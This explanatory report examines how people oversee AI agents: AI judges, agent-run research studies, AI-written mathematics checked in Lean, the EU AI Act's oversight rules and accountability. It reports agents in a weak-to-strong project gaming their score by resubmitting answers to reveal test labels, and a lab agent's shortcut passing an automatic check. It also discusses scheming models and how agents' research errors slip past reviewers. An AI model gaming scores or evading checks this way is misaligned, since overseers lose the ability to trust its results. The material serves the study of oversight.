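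People also have to settle disputed cases. In the example with 1,000 results, the better judge flags 220, and someone has to find the 80 good ones among them. People lose good work if they accept all the judge's verdicts, but the judge is of little use if they overrule it too readily.

For work that is done only a few times, validating the AI judge may be the hardest part. If the judge and an expert agree on 40 of 50 reports, the 95% confidence interval for their true agreement is still about 66% to 90%. A software company can collect 50 reviewed changes in a day, but a department that commissions ten programme evaluations a year would need five years to collect 50. By then, both the agent and the judge would probably be different models.

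## What happens when the agent's work is research?

Validating an AI judge is even harder for research, because most research questions come up only once and nobody has the right answer to compare a result with. A correct result may also be old or trivial, and only specialists can tell whether it is new and whether it matters.

Mistakes can also last a long time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Most of them believed in it without good evidence, and they gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

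### How far do expert reviewers agree?

Scientists usually rely on peer review, in which specialists read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tested its peer review in 2014 and 2021 by having two separate committees judge the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

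These figures are consistent if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. Out of 1,000 papers, each would accept 250, but only 125 would be on both lists. The committees would agree on 750 decisions: the 125 papers both accepted and the 625 both rejected. Two committees that each picked 250 papers at random would agree on about 625 decisions, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.33.

The disagreement was over papers written by people, but it also makes peer review a poor test of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If a committee accepts one poor paper in ten, a developer who submits ten poor papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

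### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the research question better than a conference reviewer would. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the findings or remember them from its training. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

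One question was whether developers can split a language model's "personality" into separate traits, then measure and control each one by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, rented processors for experiments and web access.

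The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This was better than most collaborators had expected. Of the 11 surveyed beforehand, 9 had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. Both graders said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones. But the graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the alarm paper 1 ("strong reject").

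The graders objected mainly to the agents' choice of evidence and what the agents concluded from it. For the personality paper, the agent picked five traits by hand, including cheerfulness and formality, and measured each mainly by counting words from a list. Because it had trained the model on text typical of each trait, the count could rise even if the model had learned little more than vocabulary. For the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

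AI reviewers had warned the agents about some of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems, including one that could see only the finished paper and the conference's review form. In fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent ever abandoned an approach and started again, although both finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

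These AI reviews do not show that a model can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The reviews also listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the objections as equally important.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Each paper got only one set of scores, and NeurIPS reviewers disagree a lot, although scores this low are unlikely to be just bad luck. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team had publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They also required a paper from each agent, so an agent couldn't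 report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, had similar trouble when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the alarm question. It used better data, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the one it chose. In practice, an agent would get more help than these did. OpenAI's researchers, for example, stepped in during more than half of their successful longer tasks. A researcher who saw an agent settle on its first idea after five hours could have told it to keep looking.

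### When research has a score

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the project imitated this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents had to find training methods that would let the strong model do much better than its weak supervisor.

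The score is called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The percentages are invented, but the PGRs are the project's results. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

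To make the work suitable for agents, people first chose a problem with a single measure of success, prepared the data and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

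The agents developed their methods on chat data. On new data, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one top method, but only one, on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system Anthropic uses to train its products. The model improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they applied the method too simply, so a better attempt might succeed. But a high PGR on two small models does not guarantee that a method will be useful on a large one.

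Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the right answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers caught and disqualified them, but to do so they had to look at how the agents worked as well as at the scores.

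Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for an agent's lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work. This is plausible when there is a reliable way to rank the results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had money left for more experiments, but no measure like PGR for judging which ideas were worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

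*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten known faults of language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would improve small models on all of them. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements, so a method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks but none of it on a third would score zero. For every fault, the best method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on a larger model.

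The agents' best methods also beat the ideas of 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The headline figures for deception also exaggerate the difference. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

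Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the check was loose. The methods that passed made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Drops of that size were allowed because they were within the margin of error.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5's work had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the April attempt's on a production model. However, the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the model's results on, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through further training.

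Both projects depended on someone having already found a good way to measure success. For the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before they accepted a benchmark. Methods that agents developed on only one benchmark did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Someone has to notice such a fault and work out how to measure it before agents can work on it in this way. Neither project tested whether agents can do that open-ended research themselves.

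### 722 manuscripts and a proof checker

In mathematics, a program can check even a new result if somebody writes the proof in a suitable form. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such a proof.

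The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in its own audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean has not checked.

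Checking those proofs by hand will take a long time. If 58% of the 372 groups have no Lean proof, that leaves about 216 to check. At one week each, one mathematician would need more than four years, and experts often spend months on a major result. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results.

A proof in Lean starts with a formal version of the theorem. The Lean program checks each step of the proof against fixed rules. If it accepts them all, the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing a test suite, because a proof covers every case rather than a selection of inputs.

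The guarantee applies only to the formal statement, which may not mean what a reader expects. For example, in ordinary mathematics no number x satisfies 1/x = 0. But Lean's standard mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0, because it is convenient for every division to have a result, so Lean will accept a proof that such a number exists. Every step of the proof is correct, but the theorem is not the one most people would have meant. To catch such a mismatch, a person who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

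A formal statement can also be narrower than the public claim. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine reported that a Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the proof. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the result in the published paper was narrower than the one originally announced. Lean can't detect this difference, because the announcement isn't part of the proof.

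A proof checker also can't show whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that solved them. The manager's claim relied on a website that listed the problems as "open", but its owner explained that this only meant he didn't know of a solution. The search was useful, but the results were not new, and a valid Lean proof of any of them would not have revealed that.

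Mathematicians also disagree about how much the October results matter. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that they began "a new era". Others doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific, and suspected that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not respond to *Scientific American*'s question about this. A problem that the model generated and solved may still be important, but solving it doesn't show that anyone needed the answer.

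People also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and a correct proof may be useless for that. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varies, however. Infobae quotes another mathematician who found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

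### When wrong safety research looks right

Most safety research has nothing like a proof checker. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a dangerous AI system is safe. They leave aside deliberate sabotage by the agents because they think honest mistakes would be enough to produce such evidence.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The company can't safely give the model a chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so its researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model. They then have to judge from these how the model will behave in use, and combine many such studies into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks",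 meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Human researchers make mistakes in these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would show the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and later work may use arguments that people can't follow.

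Combining the studies is risky even if each one is sound. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none can detect the danger when that assumption is wrong, the chance is about one in ten. Copies of the same agent are likely to share assumptions. A single sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts, and in that case the connection between them was easy to trace.

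In physics, later experiments exposed the mistake about the aether. With a powerful AI system, the first clear sign of a mistake might be the harm the system does after release. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the usual trial and error is not safe here, and that agents would have to do these tasks well the first time.

Chen and colleagues reply that much useful safety work avoids the problem. When agents try to reduce a known fault, a benchmark measures their success, so a fallible person doesn't have to judge it. This is a good answer for the search for fixes, where a failed method gets a low score. It doesn't help with the final estimate of risk, because someone still has to judge whether a model that does well on the benchmarks will behave well in use. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

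Current agents also give some reason for optimism. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were obviously bad, and the agents described their limitations at length. A review of the logs found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing such methods would have. But the graders of the two rejected papers had already spent months on the same questions, and few reviewers of safety research will have that experience. Anthropic also warns of an "alien science" whose ideas people can no longer check.

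Not using agents also has risks. Wen and colleagues say that alignment research has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and safety work may fall behind if other AI research speeds up and it doesn't. Whether agents help depends on how many wrong conclusions they add along with the useful ones, and how many of the wrong ones reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect reviewers to miss more of them, but they don't measure the difference.

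They discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on easier tasks that people can grade and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong supervision methods could help by training agents to evaluate research that has no score. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way of judging the harder work.

The other remedy is to divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Some forms of debate rely on the same idea. Experts may still disagree about the smaller questions, such as how much people can learn about a real model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed one. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing methods don't work well when the answers depend on the same assumptions.

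Researchers can test parts of this argument without waiting for a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents and non-expert reviewers a research problem that people have solved since the agents' training ended, so the right answer is known. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses its own agents to look for them. Like any test with planted errors, the second test would measure how well reviewers find mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

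## Who is answerable for work that nobody can fully check?

When reviewers miss a mistake in an agent's work, somebody has to answer for any harm the mistake causes. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that took effect in stages from August 2024, deals with this partly by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider (the company that supplies a high-risk system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) assigns those people. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable them to do. The right-hand column applies that list to the job-training survey.

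| What the overseer must be able to do | What that would take in the survey analysis |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies | Knowing that agents often drop incomplete records, and noticing that this one did |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Doubting a tidy report with no obvious fault |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that the £200 gain covers 1,600 of the 2,000 people, and only their wages |
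| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Being free to reject the report when a minister is waiting for it |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts safely | Pressing a stop button |

Any provider can supply a stop button, but overseers also have to know when to press it, and the provider can't give them that knowledge. The AI Act requires only that overseers be enabled to do their work "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. Its duty on automation bias is particularly weak because it concerns awareness, and even doctors trained in AI did much worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

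The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in police, migration, border and asylum work, where a wrong match can do great harm.

### Which agents the rules cover

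Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can count as high-risk. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that already needs an outside safety assessment. Or its purpose may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore covered, but one that redesigns a company's codebase usually isn't.

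The survey report would probably fall outside the list too, even in an EU country, because it evaluates a programme rather than deciding whether a particular person gets a place. Yet a wrong report could affect everyone who might have joined the programme. The Act's categories depend on how a system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, not on how hard its work is to check.

Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends heavily on how the provider describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. On that reading, many general-purpose agents would count as high-risk,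 so the official's agent might need Article 14's safeguards even though the survey analysis itself would not. An employer that turns an ordinary agent into a tool for sifting CVs could also take on the provider's duties. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Systems on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk category if they don't materially influence a decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines. On that reading, a company couldn't qualify for the exemption just by having an employee approve whatever the agent recommends.

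The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law in July 2026 postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged.

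### How would a company show that its oversight works?

Providers have little official guidance on this so far. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development in December 2025. That month, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, revised its non-binding guide to Article 14.

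AESIA's guide suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system gives some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor must notice and correct it. This resembles planting errors in a finished report to measure what share of them a reviewer catches. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real mistake. That is sensible for insulin, but doctors who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual. The guide also sets no pass mark.

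For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. Its examples involve one decision at a time, such as how much aid to give a family, which an official can reasonably review. The advice works poorly for agents because people who must approve many actions in a row tend to develop approval fatigue.

In January 2026, Singapore's government published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to limit what an agent can access, to require human approval at significant points (such as before an irreversible action), and to audit whether that approval remains effective. This advice fits the evidence on fatigue better than AESIA's does. But removing incomplete records from a working copy is neither irreversible nor obviously significant, so an organisation could follow the framework and still not ask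 about the 400 missing people.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (the 2025 paper on testing Article 14) describes the choice regulators face. They can use a checklist, which is cheap but may not show whether oversight works, or they can test how well people oversee a particular system, which is expensive and has to be repeated for other settings. The official in the survey example could easily pass a checklist because they have taken a training course, they may reject the report, and the agent has a stop button, but none of that would help them see what is wrong with the comparison group.

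### Can a requirement for oversight make things worse?

Mitchell and colleagues criticize official frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do while paying little attention to whether people realistically can. Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable.

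He argues that governments often justify adopting a risky system by saying that a person will check its output. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, so the safeguard fails, but the government has already adopted the system because of it. Officials and vendors can also blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong, and so avoid the harder question of whether anyone should have used the system.

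Whether a weak oversight requirement is worse than none depends on what would have happened without it. If the government would have rejected the system, Green is right that the promise of oversight did harm. If it would have used the system without review, a reviewer who catches half the faults is an improvement. Besides oversight, the AI Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data and risk management. If the Commission keeps its position on human involvement, companies won't be able to avoid those requirements by adding a nominal reviewer. Green's objection remains strong for systems whose safety case depends mainly on the reviewer, as it would for an agent that writes policy reports.

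That reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the design of the automation had helped to put them in that position.

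The official could be in a similar position. If the department funds a useless programme for years, an inquiry will find the official's name on the report. It may not ask who designed an agent that could drop 400 people without reporting it, or who gave someone without statistical training only an afternoon to review the result.

### What Data & Society found in a fly laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to agents. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed, then averages across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's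 average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

Another danger was that an agent could shift every label by one video frame when moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. The program would still run normally and the graph would look plausible. The lead researcher could catch a different kind of fault in a few seconds by looking at a graph of a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs should alternate, and if they don't, something went wrong at an earlier step. Only someone who knows how flies walk would think to check this.

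Passi and Singh conclude that a person can step in effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. In their experience, developers concentrate on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and neglect what the person knows and can see. Keeping more records doesn't solve the problem, because there can be too much to read. A group of five agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

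They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain the controls better, and show each user what matters for the task instead of everything. The organisations that use agents should:

- secure access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt an agent
- decide in advance what counts as an incident, including the use of a wrong method that happens to give an acceptable answer
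- name the people who may halt an agent, order a rerun or contest a result, and give them time, training and expertise
- add review at the level of the team and the whole organisation, so that the individual user isn't the only safeguard.

The laboratory cases show convincingly how a correct-looking result can hide a bad method, but they don't test the recommendations. The recommendation about clicking through to the evidence is open to some doubt, since a similar feature did not raise the catch rate in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study. Passi also co-wrote the papers by Mitchell and colleagues and by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be.

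### Why name a responsible person at all?

Someone should still be responsible. If no one is, the developer can blame the instructions, the user can blame the model, and a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejected has nobody to complain to. A named person can review the case and change the decision. They can also stop an agent when several colleagues have doubts but none is sure they have the authority to stop it.

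Responsibility also gives people a reason to check. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues that Jarmak reviews, people checked AI output more when mistakes had worse consequences. The same should hold for companies. In the earlier example, a company that bore only a tenth of the loss from a missed fault did best by skipping the review. If it bore the whole loss, it would have a strong reason to stop delegating that job, or at least to improve the review.

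That incentive works because the company can change how it does the work. An official with one afternoon and no statistician can't review the work any better, however much they fear the blame. The named person should therefore be someone who controls the time, the staff and the decision to use an agent, often a manager rather than the reviewer.

### The signature on an emergency motion

Lawyers already work under a rule of this kind. In a US bankruptcy court, a lawyer must sign each motion and, by filing it, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. In April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in Prince Global Holdings' insolvency case that cited court decisions an AI tool had made up.

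The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that lawyers from an opposing firm found the errors. Ten days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), he admitted that the filing contained invented and incorrect citations, misquoted authorities and other mistakes, and listed them in a schedule attached to the letter. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case.

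Sullivan & Cromwell had rules that should have prevented this. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Dietderich told the judge the firm hadn't properly reviewed the citations or followed its own protocols. The protocols evidently required a citation check, although the press reports don't describe its steps. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* adds that the firm's standard review also missed the errors before filing. Both the instruction to check and the later review therefore failed, even though the firm had plenty of money and a reputation to protect.

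Citations are also easy to check, because a lawyer can look up a case in a database and see within minutes whether it exists and contains the quotation. The survey's comparison group is much harder to judge, so a signature on that report would give less assurance.

The opposing lawyers found the errors because they had the skill to do so and their clients would benefit. Even then, they might have found them too late, because the motion asked for *ex parte* relief, which a judge can grant before hearing from the other side. Most agent work has no opponent. Nobody is paid to look for errors in the report on the training programme, and the people it leaves out will probably never read it.

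This case shows how having someone responsible can help after a failure. The judge knew whom to hold to account, and within days the firm had corrected the record and said it was considering changes to its training and review. But one case can't show how often signed legal work contains such errors, since the public hears only about the ones that somebody catches.

### Four possible rules

Lawmakers, professional bodies and employers could respond in several ways.

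| Rule | What an inspector could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Require a review | A signature or an entry in a log | The reviewer approves without looking closely |
| Require evidence that reviews catch errors | Results on work with planted errors | Reviewers learn to find the planted kind and miss others |
| Give reviewers time and authority | Hours per review, and whether managers respect rejections | The reviewer has time but lacks the expertise |
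| Bar delegation where no adequate review exists | Whether anyone has shown that the review is adequate | The ban stops useful work, and people make the same mistakes by hand |

Requiring a review is the easiest rule to write. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), cites a federal judge in Texas who makes lawyers certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. Such a certificate may remind a careless lawyer to check the text. But it adds little where people already have to sign, as Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers did, and on its own it is open to Green's objection.

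Green would instead require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts a system, and would then put the decision to public scrutiny. In a simple test of this kind, a regulator might want 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 80% of a certain kind of error. A reviewer who finds every planted error would need 14 of them to pass, because someone with a true catch rate of 80% would find all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). With one miss, the number needed rises to 22. A department that commissions ten evaluations a year would struggle to run that test alone, but a professional body could prepare a set of altered reports for many departments to use. Departments would still learn little about whether reviewers catch faults that the body hadn't thought of.

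Overseers need time and authority for any of this to work. The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time they need. Employers could record the hours spent on each review and how often managers overrule a reviewer's rejection. The web-agent studies suggest that more time alone may not help much.

A ban makes sense where a mistake could do serious harm, nobody has shown that reviewers can catch it, and no later check is likely to reveal it. Regulators would have to compare agents with the people who would otherwise do the work, because a human analyst might also have dropped the incomplete records. They would also need to define "adequate", which again requires evidence. A narrower version, based on the Act's rule on biometric matches, would let the agent do the work but forbid anyone to act on it until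 competent people had confirmed it separately. In the survey analysis, the agent could clean the data and calculate the tables, but the department could not fund the programme on the basis of the £200 figure until a statistician had chosen a comparison group without seeing the agent's.

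## Which parts of the human role are likely to last?

A department that requires a statistician to choose the comparison group does so because statisticians currently choose better than agents. That reason would disappear if agents overtook them. The department's right to decide whether to fund the programme doesn't depend on skill in the same way. An outside economist might decide more wisely but hasn't been given the authority to do so.

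People often say that agents will do the work and humans will supply the judgement. That judgement covers at least six roles, which humans hold for different reasons.

| Role | In the survey analysis | Why a person has it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Asking whether the programme raised earnings, not whether people enjoyed it | The choice belongs to the department |
| Saying what counts as good | Deciding how much a gain of £50 a month is worth | The choice belongs to the department, though measuring the gain takes skill |
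| Detecting faults | Noticing the 400 missing people | Skill |
| Deciding what to trust | Judging whether the £200 figure is reliable enough to use | Mostly skill |
| Authorising use | Funding the programme because of the report | The department has the legal power |
| Bearing responsibility | Answering to an inquiry if the report is wrong | Others need someone they can hold to account |

Some decisions that appear to set a goal only choose a method for reaching one. For example, a company picking its next experiment may already have the goal of making its software faster. Whoever predicts the results best is then best placed to choose the experiment, and an agent could become the best predictor.

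### Will agents take over judgement too?

Anthropic says its researchers are still better than Claude at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Its main evidence that this lead is shrinking is the test mentioned earlier, which used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour.

The moments come from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Anthropic showed its models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The models' win rate rose from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to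 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the two results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gain would run from about 1 to 25 points, so the models probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

The 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice could be improved, and says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison. At the 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share w of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are good choices. The model would then win this share of all decisions:

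0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if 68% of decisions were detours. These estimates are rough, because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% figure is not specific to Mythos Preview. But they suggest that a researcher should ask the model for ideas when stuck rather than hand over every decision. Noticing that one is stuck is also part of judgement, but the test didn't measure it because Anthropic had already found the detours.

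The Claude judge may also have favoured Claude's suggestions, as the AI judge in Krumdick and colleagues' study favoured its own model's spreadsheets. It didn't always prefer Claude's suggestions at the 127 good moments, but it may still have a smaller bias.

Anthropic's other figure, the rise to 76% success on the most open-ended coding tasks, also depends on a Claude judge. The judge counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Users who check less carefully make fewer corrections, so the rate could rise without the work getting better. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. Only the method was open-ended in this task, since everybody already wanted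 the crashes to stop.

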